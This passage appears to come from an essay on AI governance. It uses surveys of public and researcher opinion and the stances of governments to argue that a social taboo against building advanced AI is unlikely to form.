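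Fear of AI can work against restraint in its military use. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. They describe public opinion as "conditionally permissive". Contrary to their expectation, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Perhaps some respondents wanted their own country to have a technology they feared in other hands. The survey did not ask about a ban on general AI, but it suggests that warnings about danger don't automatically create a taboo.

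AI researchers are divided on how fast AI should progress. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, about 35 percent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while about 38 percent preferred faster progress. Opinions may have changed since then, but the survey found nothing like the near-universal condemnation of He Jiankui.

Governments are further from a taboo. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is a norm about using the technology. A leader who sees building the most capable systems as a victory, as Trump's remarks suggest he does, has no reason to be ashamed of a breakout.
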